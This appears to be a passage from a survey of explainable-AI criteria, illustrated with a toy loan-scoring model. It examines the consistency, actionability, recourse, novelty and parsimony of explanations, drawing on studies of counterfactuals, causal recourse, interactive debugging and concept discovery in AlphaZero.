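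Another response is to train the model so that explainers agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes including agreement between explainers in the training objective, which lets developers control how much the explainers disagree. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct when the model was trained to produce it.

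### Reasons given to different people

If P compares letters with the neighbour who got a loan on a low income, P will wonder how a low income can be the reason for a refusal. Cynthia Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik proposed explanations that avoid such conflicts. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, set out their three requirements for a rule that explains a bad outcome:

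- relevance: the rule applies to the person who asked
- global consistency: the model gives the bad outcome to everyone the rule applies to
- interpretability: the rule has few conditions.

"Low income" fails the second requirement, but "low income and blemished history" meets all three. Global consistency means being 100% sound over every possible applicant. A globally consistent rule serves the same purpose as a minimal sufficient reason if none of its conditions can be removed, except that it can also use ranges, such as an income of 500 or less.

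A counterfactual explanation can be true for one person and still seem inconsistent with how someone else was treated. Geng, Schleich and Suciu give the example of Bob, who is refused life insurance and told that he would have got it if he did not smoke. This is true, but Bob feels unfairly treated because his friend Charlie smokes and has insurance. A rule that everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140 is refused would show Bob how his case differs from Charlie's, although it would not show him what to do.

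Like a minimal sufficient reason, a globally consistent rule can take a lot of computation to prove, so Rudin and Shaposhnik's method checks only the people in a database. The later method uses software that searches for counterfactuals. To test "low income" for P, the software would keep income low and search for any change to the other features that leads to approval. It would find that a clean history with few open loans does, so the rule needs another condition. Adding either "blemished history" or "many open loans" removes every exception.

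The method works because every globally consistent rule must include at least one of the features that a counterfactual changes. Otherwise the rule would still apply after the change and would predict a refusal, even though the model approves the loan. P's counterfactual changes only income, so every such rule for P includes income. The second counterfactual changes history and open loans, so every such rule also includes at least one of these. The shortest rules that meet both conditions are P's two minimal sufficient reasons.

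On census data, 97.4% of the rules from the database method had exceptions, as did about 87% of those from Anchor, a popular method that requires rules to hold only with high probability. These exceptions include combinations of features that no real person has, so customers would see contradictions less often than these percentages imply. The newer method may also miss an exception if the counterfactual software tries only some of the possible values.

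### When inconsistency is a defect

Inconsistency is most worrying when it lets a lender choose the explanation. If its explainer varies between runs, the lender can rerun it until it gives a reason that customers will not dispute. Mishra and colleagues describe a worse version, in which a dishonest firm shows its auditors a model that is as accurate as the real one but has explanations that hide the bias. Both tactics depend on there being more than one possible explanation.

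But often more than one explanation is true, as with P's two reasons, and an explainer that didn't show this would be less informative. If explanations differ because of sampling noise, the lender should use more samples. Hwang and colleagues also recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. If they differ because several are true, averaging them is a mistake. An average of P's two reasons would include income every time and credit history and open loans half the time each, which suggests that each of those two mattered half as much as income. The lender should instead give P both reasons: "Your low income was enough for a refusal when combined with either your credit history or your open loans."

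The lender could also make its explainer consistent by always testing the features in the same order. P would then always get the same reason but would never learn about the other reason. If the lender instead gave every refused applicant the explanation "Your score was below 4", the explanation would pass all five tests and always be true, but P would learn almost nothing from it.

Some real methods also become more consistent but less accurate. Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background with a summary of the data made up of typical cases, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the large set of borrowers, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the full data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

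## Actionability, or whether the person can do something with it

An explanation is actionable to the extent that the person who receives it can use it to pursue a goal. A letter that only told applicants "Your score was below 4" would not help any of them get a loan. Different people also have different goals. P wants to reverse the decision, an analyst at the lender may want to correct the model, and a loan officer who gets the model's score as advice has to decide whether to follow it.

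### The cheapest change that works

Recourse is a feasible set of actions by which a person can reverse a model's decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat the search for it as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's current features, a is a change to them, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes that this applicant could make. The solution is the easiest change in A(x) that leads to approval. Wachter's original method for finding counterfactuals doesn't restrict changes to A(x), so it could produce a counterfactual that requires an applicant to become younger.

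For P and Q, there are few enough changes to check by hand.

| Change | P's score (now 1) | Q's score (now 3) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 4, approved | Q already has one |
| Clean credit history | 3, refused | 5, approved |
| Few open loans | 3, refused | 5, approved |
| Turning 25 | P is already over 25 | 4, approved |
| Clean history and few open loans | 5, approved | 7, approved |

SHAP ranks the open loans first for P's score, but clearing them would leave P a point short. Of the two changes in the table that work for P, increasing income is probably easier, if P can do it, because a blemish usually stays on a credit record for years.

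Q needs one point, and turning 25 is the smallest change that would provide it. Q cannot change their age, so age is not in A(x), and the smallest remaining change is probably to clear the open loans. SHAP ranks open loans first for Q as well, so acting on the top-ranked feature would work for Q but not for P.

Sometimes no feasible change works. If P cannot earn more or remove the blemish, P can never score more than 3. "Low income and blemished history" is one of P's minimal sufficient reasons, and a minimal sufficient reason made up entirely of things a person cannot change proves that they have no recourse. This reason applies to 80% of the lender's refused applicants. For models that add up weighted features, Ustun and colleagues use software that either finds the easiest feasible change that works or proves that none exists. An ordinary search for counterfactuals may find nothing even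 when such a change exists.

Developers can remove people's recourse without intending to. Ustun and colleagues fitted a series of models to the records of 30,000 credit card customers, with an increasingly strong penalty for using many features. The error rate hardly changed, but the models with the strongest penalties left some people without recourse. Among those who still had it, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles, up from 20. The people without recourse all lacked it because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Developers could restore their recourse by recording whether they had defaulted recently instead.

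In a second experiment, on a different dataset, the researchers trained a model without anyone under 35. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under this model and 0.14 under one trained on all ages.

### Important features that do not help

Lenders in the United States commonly explain a loan refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found that such lists often give people "reasons without recourse", because they could not get the loan by changing any single feature on the list.

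One test used a simple model fitted to the records of 5,842 people, apparently applicants for credit secured on their homes. Of the people it refused, 41.0% could have got approval by changing one feature, 36.8% would have had to change at least two, and 22.2% could have done nothing to get approved. SHAP's list of up to four features included one that would have been enough to change by itself for only 22.7% of refused people, and LIME's list did so for 7.3%.

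Cheon and colleagues report these results as failures, with 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists containing no feature that helps. Those figures include the 59% of people whom no single change could have helped, so it is fairer to compare the success rates with the 41.0% that a perfect list would have reached. The test also counts a list as unhelpful if its features work only in combination. A list that told P about both credit history and open loans would count as unhelpful, although changing both would bring approval.

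A common remedy is to drop features that nobody can change, such as age, before making the list. That raised SHAP's figure only from 22.7% to 29.7%. Cheon and colleagues instead rank each feature by a responsiveness score:

responsiveness = feasible changes to the feature that lead to approval ÷ all feasible changes to it

For P, income scores 1 and the other features score 0.

Naming a responsive feature can still mislead people if they aren't told how far, or in which direction, to change it. In another dataset, where the model was a large collection of decision trees, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, by changing income alone, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. A letter that mentioned income without saying which way to change it would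 have led this applicant to try to earn more.

### Changes that cause other changes

A counterfactual holds constant every feature it doesn't change, but people who change one thing about their lives usually change others too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, which is $25,000 too low.

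The obvious counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance. The model gives the balance five times the weight of salary, so the total would rise by $10,000 + $15,000 = $25,000, and a salary of $85,000 would be enough.

Karimi and colleagues rewrite the recourse problem to look for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the smallest change in features. Their method works out how each action would change all the features, then runs the model on the result. For a 32-year-old man in a dataset of German borrowers, it advised asking for $800 less and applying a year later, while the ordinary method advised waiting six years. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for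 another. These figures are calculated from an assumed diagram of which features affect which, and nobody followed the advice.

Side effects can also ruin a plan. For example, an applicant over 25 with a low income, a clean history and many open loans scores 3 with our lender, and the counterfactual "few open loans" would raise the score to 5. But if the applicant closes the loans by persuading creditors to accept less than the full debt, and the lender treats that as a blemish, the applicant gains two points for loans and loses two for history, which leaves the score at 3.

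The distinction between features that people can and cannot change is also too simple. Karimi and colleagues add a middle category for features that people can change only by changing something else. They put credit scores there, and credit history arguably belongs there too, because P can change it only indirectly, such as by paying bills on time.

The weakness of causal recourse is that it requires knowing what causes what. The lender can use its own model to calculate how income affects the score, but it needs evidence from outside the model to predict how a second job would affect P's debts.

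### Advice that stops working

P may need a year or two to raise a low income, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often replacing the model makes advice fail. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it refused, retrained the same type of model on newer or corrected data, and checked whether the new model would accept people who had followed the advice exactly. The table shows the share of advice that failed when they retrained on a corrected set of German credit records.

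| Type of model | Wachter's counterfactuals | Ustun's method | A causal method by Karimi and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Random forest | 37% | 35% | 96% |
| Boosted trees | 24% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 100% | Not reported |
| Larger neural network | 0% | 0% | Found no advice to give |

The failure rates vary so much with the combination of model and method that a single figure would mean little, and no type of model looks safe. With records of bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, advice based on boosted trees almost never failed, while advice based on logistic regression failed about 97% of the time, even though the old and new models were both at least 94% accurate.

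Rawal and colleagues also argue mathematically that advice that takes less effort to follow is more likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the threshold. If the lender raised the threshold to 5, a high income would no longer be enough for P. A clean history and few open loans would still be enough, but would take P longer to achieve. Methods that search for the change requiring the least effort therefore tend to find fragile ones.

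Advice can fail even if the lender keeps the same scoring model. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers lenders and other institutions that can accept only a limited number of people. If many refused applicants follow the advice and improve their scores, the threshold has to rise, and some of them will miss it again. Because the applicant's own circumstances can also change, *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) models recourse as repeated decisions about a person whose hidden conditions may differ the second time.

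A lender could avoid much of this by promising to honour its advice until a stated date. Whether it can afford to do so depends on whether people who follow the advice become more likely to repay.

### Getting the loan or becoming a better borrower

Suppose Q combines several loans into one large loan. Q now has few open loans and 5 points, and the model approves the application. But Q owes as much as before and may be no more likely to repay.

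König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which reverses the model's decision, from improvement, which changes the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An infected visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted but is still infected. Karimi's causal method can still give this kind of advice, because it accounts for how features affect each other but is designed only to reverse the decision.

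König and colleagues' alternative recommends the easiest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified. They compared it with the two older methods on simulated data. When the model could be gamed easily, the older methods got people accepted but improved the qualifications of almost none of them. In a hiring example, the older methods recommended that rejected programmers add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a website for sharing code, while the new method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

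The new method's advice takes more effort, so P might reasonably prefer the old kind. But if many applicants game a feature, it stops predicting anything, and the lender's next model will give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that predicts college grades. After the researchers refitted the model to data that included people who had followed its advice, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% under both of the older methods but did not change under the improvement method. The researchers had deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so the size of the fall doesn't predict what would happen to real applicants, but it shows how advice can stop working when many people follow it.

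In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put part of the responsibility on the lender. They design the model and the advice together, allowing for how applicants will respond, and retrain until the model stops changing. They prove that it will stop changing if people do not respond too strongly to the advice. On credit data, models that accounted for the actions' real effects gave people less reason to manipulate irrelevant features.

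Improvement is a sensible goal if the lender's criteria are fair. König and colleagues (2022) accept that gaming may be justified when the criteria are unfair, and they separate recourse from contesting a decision. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model did, including the parts that nobody can change. Q's age made the difference between refusal and approval. A letter that mentioned only open loans would give Q good advice, but Q would not learn about the age rule and so could not object to it. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whose decision cannot change and notifying developers or regulators instead. Q's case is a reason to doubt that suggestion, because the people left without an explanation would be those with the most reason to object.

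### Correcting the model

Q might also find that the lender's records list some loans as open when they closed last year. Correcting the records would get Q approved without any change to Q or the model. If the problem is in the model itself, somebody has to be able to change it, and the best-known experiment on this let ordinary users do so.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built a program that looked like an email reader and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. For each message, it showed the words that had influenced the prediction, the effect of the folder sizes and its confidence. A bar chart showed how strongly the program associated each word with each sport, and users could add words, remove them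 or drag the bars up and down.

Dragging a bar changed the model directly. The program estimated how typical a word was of a topic as follows:

probability of the word = (virtual count + real count) ÷ (virtual and real counts of all words)

The real count is how often the word occurs in the messages already labelled with that topic, and the virtual count normally starts at 1. Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and "ice" accounts for 4 of those. Its probability is (4 + 1) ÷ (90 + 10), or 5%. If a user drags the bar until the virtual count for "ice" is 11, the probability rises to (4 + 11) ÷ (90 + 20), or about 14%. This has the same effect as adding ten more occurrences of "ice" to the hockey messages.

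The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version. The other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by putting messages in the right folder. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

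| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the program's short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In the program that people used, the group with explanations did better than the group without them, with about a quarter as many labels. Each person in the group with explanations also added about 34 words to the program's list and removed about 8, including most of the ten it had started with. The result reversed when the researchers later refitted each person's model using all the words in the messages that person had labelled. A model with many features can learn more from 182 examples than from 47, and the short word list had limited the effect of the other group's labels. After the same number of corrections, the group without explanations was never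 ahead. Correcting a model through its explanations therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label, which is often true of loans, because a lender may wait years to find out who repays.

The group with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. However, during the test they could see a list of important words like the one in the program, and the other group could not. Some of the difference may reflect what they could look up rather than what they had learned.

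Kulesza and colleagues based the program on two sets of principles. The first set repeats the advice from their music study, to be sound and complete without overwhelming people. The second is about corrections:

- Be actionable: users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself.
- Be reversible: users should be able to undo a correction that makes things worse.
- Always honour user feedback: people stop giving feedback to a system that appears to ignore it.
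- Show incremental changes: users should see what each correction did, even if the effect is small.

No lender would let P adjust the weights on its loan model, but an analyst could use the same kind of display. "Always honour user feedback" would then need a limit, because the email users' corrections affected only them, while an analyst's correction changes the decisions about thousands of applicants.

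### Deciding whether to follow advice

A loan officer who sees a model's score can do many things besides accept or reject it. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or assigned students to courses. They asked what information people would want and what they would do with it, then catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Some actions take place in the system, such as opening a patient's record, some take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist, and the rest are changes of mind.

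Mansi and colleagues argue that explanations have to support action, and that researchers should test whether they do. A designer would state in advance which action each piece of information is meant to support, then watch whether people take that action. Mansi and colleagues point to studies in which explanations did well on technical tests but doctors and teachers could do little with them at work.

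The catalogue is a good source of ideas for such tests, but it is not evidence that any explanation passes them. The participants described what they would do with a mock-up that did not respond to clicks, and the researchers did not measure whether their decisions would have been good. The third group of actions is a particular problem because, if greater trust counts as a successful action, a persuasive false explanation will pass the test. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." A stricter test would measure whether people trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

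Judging explanations by action could also undervalue those that correctly lead people to do nothing. A regulator who examines a model and finds no fault has learned something important. So has an applicant who learns that no feasible change would get them a loan and applies elsewhere. It would be better to judge explanations by the decisions they improve, including decisions not to act.

### Whether actionability belongs to the explanation

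One objection is that actionability depends on the person receiving the explanation, so it isn't a property of the explanation itself. "A high income would have been enough" is useful to someone who has just turned down a promotion, but not to someone who can't work longer hours because they care for a parent. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly points out that recourse methods usually rule out changes that are impossible for everyone, such as getting younger, but can still recommend changes that are unrealistic for a particular person.

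The objection is right that nobody can score a letter for actionability without knowing who will read it, but we can still measure the explanation's effect by keeping the person the same and changing the letter. Suppose P could either earn more or clear the open loans. After reading "you lost the most points for your open loans", P may well spend a year clearing them and be refused again. If the letter instead said that a high income would have been enough, P would work on earning more.

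The recourse formula separates the person, described by A(x), from the explanation, which is actionable if it identifies a change in A(x) that works. A lender can state its assumptions about what applicants can do and report the share of refused applicants whose letters include a feasible change that leads to approval. Its judgment of what is feasible will be wrong for some applicants, because it knows little about their lives. Ustun and colleagues partly solve this by listing several options, each changing a different set of features, and letting the applicant choose. P's letter could read, "You would have got the loan with a high income, or with both a clean credit history and few open loans."

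If P can do none of these things, the lender would have to change the model to make the letter actionable. Rewording the letter would not be enough.

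## Novelty, or whether the explanation says something new

"You would have got the loan with a high income" is true and gives P something to aim for, but P could have guessed it. An explanation is novel to the extent that it tells the explainee something unknown or unexpected. Discussions of this property, including Sokol and Flach's, mix three different things:

- The cause is rare. Only 10% of applicants have many open loans, so the loans stand out in P's application.
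- The explainee did not know about it. P may never have heard that lenders count open loans.
- The explainee believed otherwise. P may think that having several loans impresses a lender, because it shows that other lenders trust P.

An explanation can be novel in one of these ways but not another. "You have many open loans" cites a rare fact that P already knows. "You got a point for being 25 or over" is true of 80% of applicants, but it might well be new to them.

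### Why people cite unusual causes

People explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by its faulty seals, not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, although both contributed. Miller uses this example to illustrate the abnormal conditions model, which Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed and tested in two experiments in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*. According to the model, people compare the case with what normally happens and pick the necessary condition that is abnormal. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, whereas most shuttles do not have faulty seals. Hilton and Slugoski pointed out that people's judgements departed systematically from the predictions of earlier models, which held that people find causes by noticing what tends to accompany the effect.

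Miller suggests using abnormality to infer the comparison that a question leaves out. If P asks only "Why did you refuse me?", the explainer can take this to mean "Why did you refuse me, when you approve the typical applicant?" and look for what is unusual about P.

In the Challenger example, people leave out the oxygen, and Cheng and Novick (1991) describe two rival accounts of why. In one, speakers leave out whatever they assume the listener already knows. In the other, which Cheng and Novick favour, a cause has to make a difference among the events in question, and oxygen makes none because it is present at every launch. The example can't show which account is right, because oxygen is both normal and known to everyone.

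*Attribution in conversational context*, the study by Slugoski and colleagues about George's assault charge, is evidence that the listener's knowledge matters. The study also found that people who watch closely how they come across to others did not adapt their explanations more than other people did, and if anything adapted them less.

The study counts these results as support for Hilton and Slugoski, because abnormality in their model depends on the background that speaker and listener share. Software that looks only for rare feature values therefore uses only part of their idea.

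### Measuring rarity

A standard measure of how unusual something is comes from information theory:

surprisal = −log₂(share of cases that have the value)

A feature value shared by half of all applicants carries 1 bit, and each halving of that share adds another bit. The last column of the table shows Cheng and Novick's idea applied to the loan model, as the refusal rate among applicants with the feature value minus the rate among those without it.

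| Fact about P | Share of applicants | Surprisal | Difference in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 50% | 1.0 bit | 36 points |
| Blemished history | 30% | 1.7 bits | 46 points |
| Many open loans | 10% | 3.3 bits | 38 points |

Because the features are independent, we can add their bits. Of P's two minimal sufficient reasons, "low income and many open loans" has 4.3 bits and "low income and blemished history" has 2.7. A lender would therefore name the loans if it wanted the more unusual explanation, or the credit history if it wanted the factor that makes the most difference among its applicants.

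Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, measures rarity by counting cases. An explanation has more "anomaly" when its conditions explain fewer cases, and more "generality" when they explain more. The reason that names loans covers 5% of applicants and the one that names history covers 15%, so for P the first ranks higher on anomaly and the second on generality. People like both unusual causes and general explanations, but the lender cannot provide both in a single reason.

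A fact can have high surprisal without affecting the model. P might live in a lighthouse, for example, which is much rarer than having many loans. The lender should therefore use surprisal only to choose among explanations that are already sound. Adding detail also raises the score. "Seven open loans, two of them from furniture shops" is rarer than "many open loans" but doesn't explain the refusal any better.

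The score also depends on who else applies. At a debt-consolidation lender, perhaps 60% of applicants would have many open loans. The reason based on open loans would then carry only 0.7 bits, and the one based on credit history would be more surprising, although neither P nor the model had changed.

People consider more than improbability when they choose a cause. Miller describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to undo his change of routine, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that this was not always the least likely event in the story. Participants who instead imagined being the teenager's relatives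 more often undid something the teenager had done. In other experiments, people preferred deliberate actions to natural events as explanations. Surprisal depends only on probability, so it does not capture the effects of deliberateness or point of view.

### What the reader already knows

P already knows about the open loans but may not know that the model counts them. A reason in a letter states a fact about the applicant and claims that this fact affected the decision. Surprisal measures only how rare the fact is.

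We can apply the same formula to the claim by using P's expectations instead of population shares. If P was 90% sure that open loans would count against the application, learning that they did gives P only 0.15 bits of information. If P had no idea either way, it gives 1 bit. If P thought there was a 5% chance, it gives 4.3 bits. For a yes-or-no claim, anything above 1 bit means that P had thought the opposite more likely.

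The hard part is finding out what P expected, and the simplest way is to ask. On its website, the lender could let applicants pick the factors they think counted before showing them the explanation, and then begin the explanation with a sound reason they did not pick. A lender that cannot ask could survey earlier applicants and begin with whatever surprised most of them, though this might not surprise P.

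What people know also changes as they read. Leake, who studied how programs can construct everyday explanations, criticised systems that choose the most plausible explanation without considering how people's information needs change. Miller adds that a system that explains every decision unprompted may become distracting, because users need less explanation as they learn how it behaves. P reads one letter, but a loan officer might read forty times a week that open loans lowered the score. By the second month, the officer would learn more from a system that explained only the scores that didn't fit the usual pattern.

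### Agreement with what the reader already believes

Coherence conflicts with novelty only if the explanation contradicts something the explainee believes. If P had no opinion about open loans, the fact that they count is both new to P and coherent with P's beliefs.

The argument for coherence is that an explanation does no good if nobody accepts it. Sokol and Flach write that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their beliefs. People rarely care about the reasoning behind a prediction they expected, unless it is badly flawed. If a prediction surprises them, they compare the explanation with their own understanding, and the explainer should find and fill the gaps.

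But a lender that fits its letters to what applicants believe will also confirm their mistakes. Sokol and Flach's compromise is to respect only correct beliefs, which leaves open whether a belief must be correct about the world or about the model. P may rightly believe that higher earners are more likely to repay, but a model can still treat a higher income as a disadvantage, as one did with the applicant who could have got a loan only by earning less. An explanation that respected P's belief would then be wrong about the model.

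"Correct" must therefore mean correct about the model. On that reading the compromise follows from soundness, because true statements about the model cannot contradict each other. Coherence can still guide the wording. If an explanation goes against what most readers think, the writer of the letter can acknowledge this: "You might expect several loans to count in your favour, but our model counts them against you."

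Iser goes further and rejects coherence as a test of explanations that come with a proof. If such an explanation conflicts with established knowledge, so does the model, and the conflict is a reason to examine the model. Iser accepts that the test may make sense for methods such as LIME, which can be wrong. Someone then has to determine whether a strange explanation comes from a strange model or from an error in the explanation method.

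Some participants in Krishna and colleagues' study chose explanations that matched their intuition. But people do not always reject explanations that contradict their beliefs, since deceptive explanations changed people's minds in Danry and colleagues' study.

An experiment by Preston and Epley, which Miller describes, suggests that connecting an unfamiliar claim to familiar facts makes it more believable. Each participant received a claim that psychologists generally accept but most of the public does not know. One group listed observations that the claim could explain, another listed observations that could explain the claim, and a control group did neither. Both listing groups thought the claim more likely to be true than the control group did. The same technique would presumably make false claims more believable too.

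### Teaching grandmasters something new

An explanation could also reveal something that nobody knew. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its neural network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans lacked.

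1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They searched for a weighted sum of the network's internal signals, using as few signals as possible, that was at least as high for the preferred line at every step. Each such set of weights counted as a candidate concept.
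3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. The pupil was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and then faced others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested the remaining concepts for novelty, which eliminated another 27.1% of them.

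About 1.7% of the candidates survived both filters. For the novelty test, the researchers recorded the network's internal signals on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns:

novelty = error when rebuilding from human games − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's games

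They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This test measures rarity. It shows that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a grandmaster could know an idea that rarely comes up in play.

The researchers therefore tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. For teaching, the researchers used only AlphaZero's moves, without naming or describing the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

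| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies.

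The study also had no control group. The early version of AlphaZero learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They present the study as a proof of concept.

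In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, and retreated to the grandmaster's square only after the pawn had advanced. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without it, White would have been losing. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare this kind of sacrifice went against the usual principles. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. He called another of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural".

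The researchers could describe this concept only loosely. They point out that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, because the words come from those ideas. The more novel a concept is, the harder it may be to explain except through examples.

### Surprising explanations in science

Grandmasters have good reason to take AlphaZero's surprising moves seriously, because it plays better than they do. A scientist who trains a model on experimental data has no such assurance. Scientists also need a different kind of explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observe in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that requests to explain AI usually concern a particular model or decision rather than general scientific laws. A scientist, however, may hope to learn a general relationship from the model.

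Iser proposes a cycle in which researchers train a model, and software derives exact explanations from it and selects some of them. The researchers then compare these with existing knowledge and test the interesting ones by experiment. The results provide new data for the next model. Iser treats every explanation, even one that describes the model perfectly, as a hypothesis that new observations could refute.

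Novelty is a sensible filter here, because nobody needs an experiment to confirm what is already known, but it also raises the proportion of errors. Suppose a model has learned 100 relationships, of which 80 are familiar and real, 5 are surprising discoveries, and 15 are surprising accidents of the data. Accidents make up 15% of all the relationships but 75% of the surprising ones. Experiments can separate the discoveries from the accidents, but P cannot run any, so P cannot tell whether a surprising reason reflects something real about borrowers or a quirk of the lender's data.

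### How seldom researchers measure novelty

Nauta and colleagues did not count how many papers measured novelty, but only about one in five of the papers they reviewed tested its method on users, which sets a rough upper limit. Without users, researchers cannot directly observe whether an explanation told anyone something new. Rarity is much easier to measure, since computing surprisal takes one line of code and a table of past applicants, but a high score would not show that P had learned anything.

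The chess study's design would work for loans too. Researchers could ask people to predict the model's decisions on several applications, show them explanations of those decisions, and then ask for predictions on new applications. A control group that saw only the decisions would show how much of any improvement came from the explanations.

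## Parsimony, or how short an explanation should be

The lender can shorten P's letter by leaving out whatever P already knows. But "short" can mean citing few causes, using few words or taking little effort to understand, and an explanation can be short in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the lender used "Category C" to mean a low income with a blemished credit history. "You are in Category C" has five words, but it cites two causes, and P has to look up the category to learn what they are.

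Very short texts can demand more attention than longer ones. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles that disclosed the use of AI. One-line notices increased the load on readers' attention, but detailed notices did not. Interviews suggested that one-line notices left readers unsure what the AI had done. Readers' own ratings of their effort did not differ, so the extra load was probably small.

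### Measures of size

Researchers usually measure parsimony by counting the parts of an explanation. What they count depends on its form.

| Measure | Form of explanation | Size in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Attribution or counterfactual | 4 in P's attribution, 1 in P's counterfactual |
| Number of conditions | Rule | 2 in each of P's minimal sufficient reasons, 3 in Q's |
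| Number of rules | Set of rules | 3 for all refusals, 4 for all approvals |
| Number of questions (nodes) | Decision tree | 6 for the whole model |
| Description length | Anything that can be written in a code | Depends on the code |

A decision tree that starts with income can reproduce the loan model with six questions. Q would have to answer four of them, about income, credit history, open loans and age, but Q's minimal sufficient reason leaves out income. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* that the path through a tree is often longer than the explanation needs to be. Even a readable model may therefore need a separate step to shorten its explanations.

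Description length is the number of symbols needed to write something in an agreed code. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists several formal measures of simplicity, including Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. Measuring length lets us compare a rule with a tree or an attribution, but the result depends on the code. For example, "Category C" is a short description only for people who know what it means.

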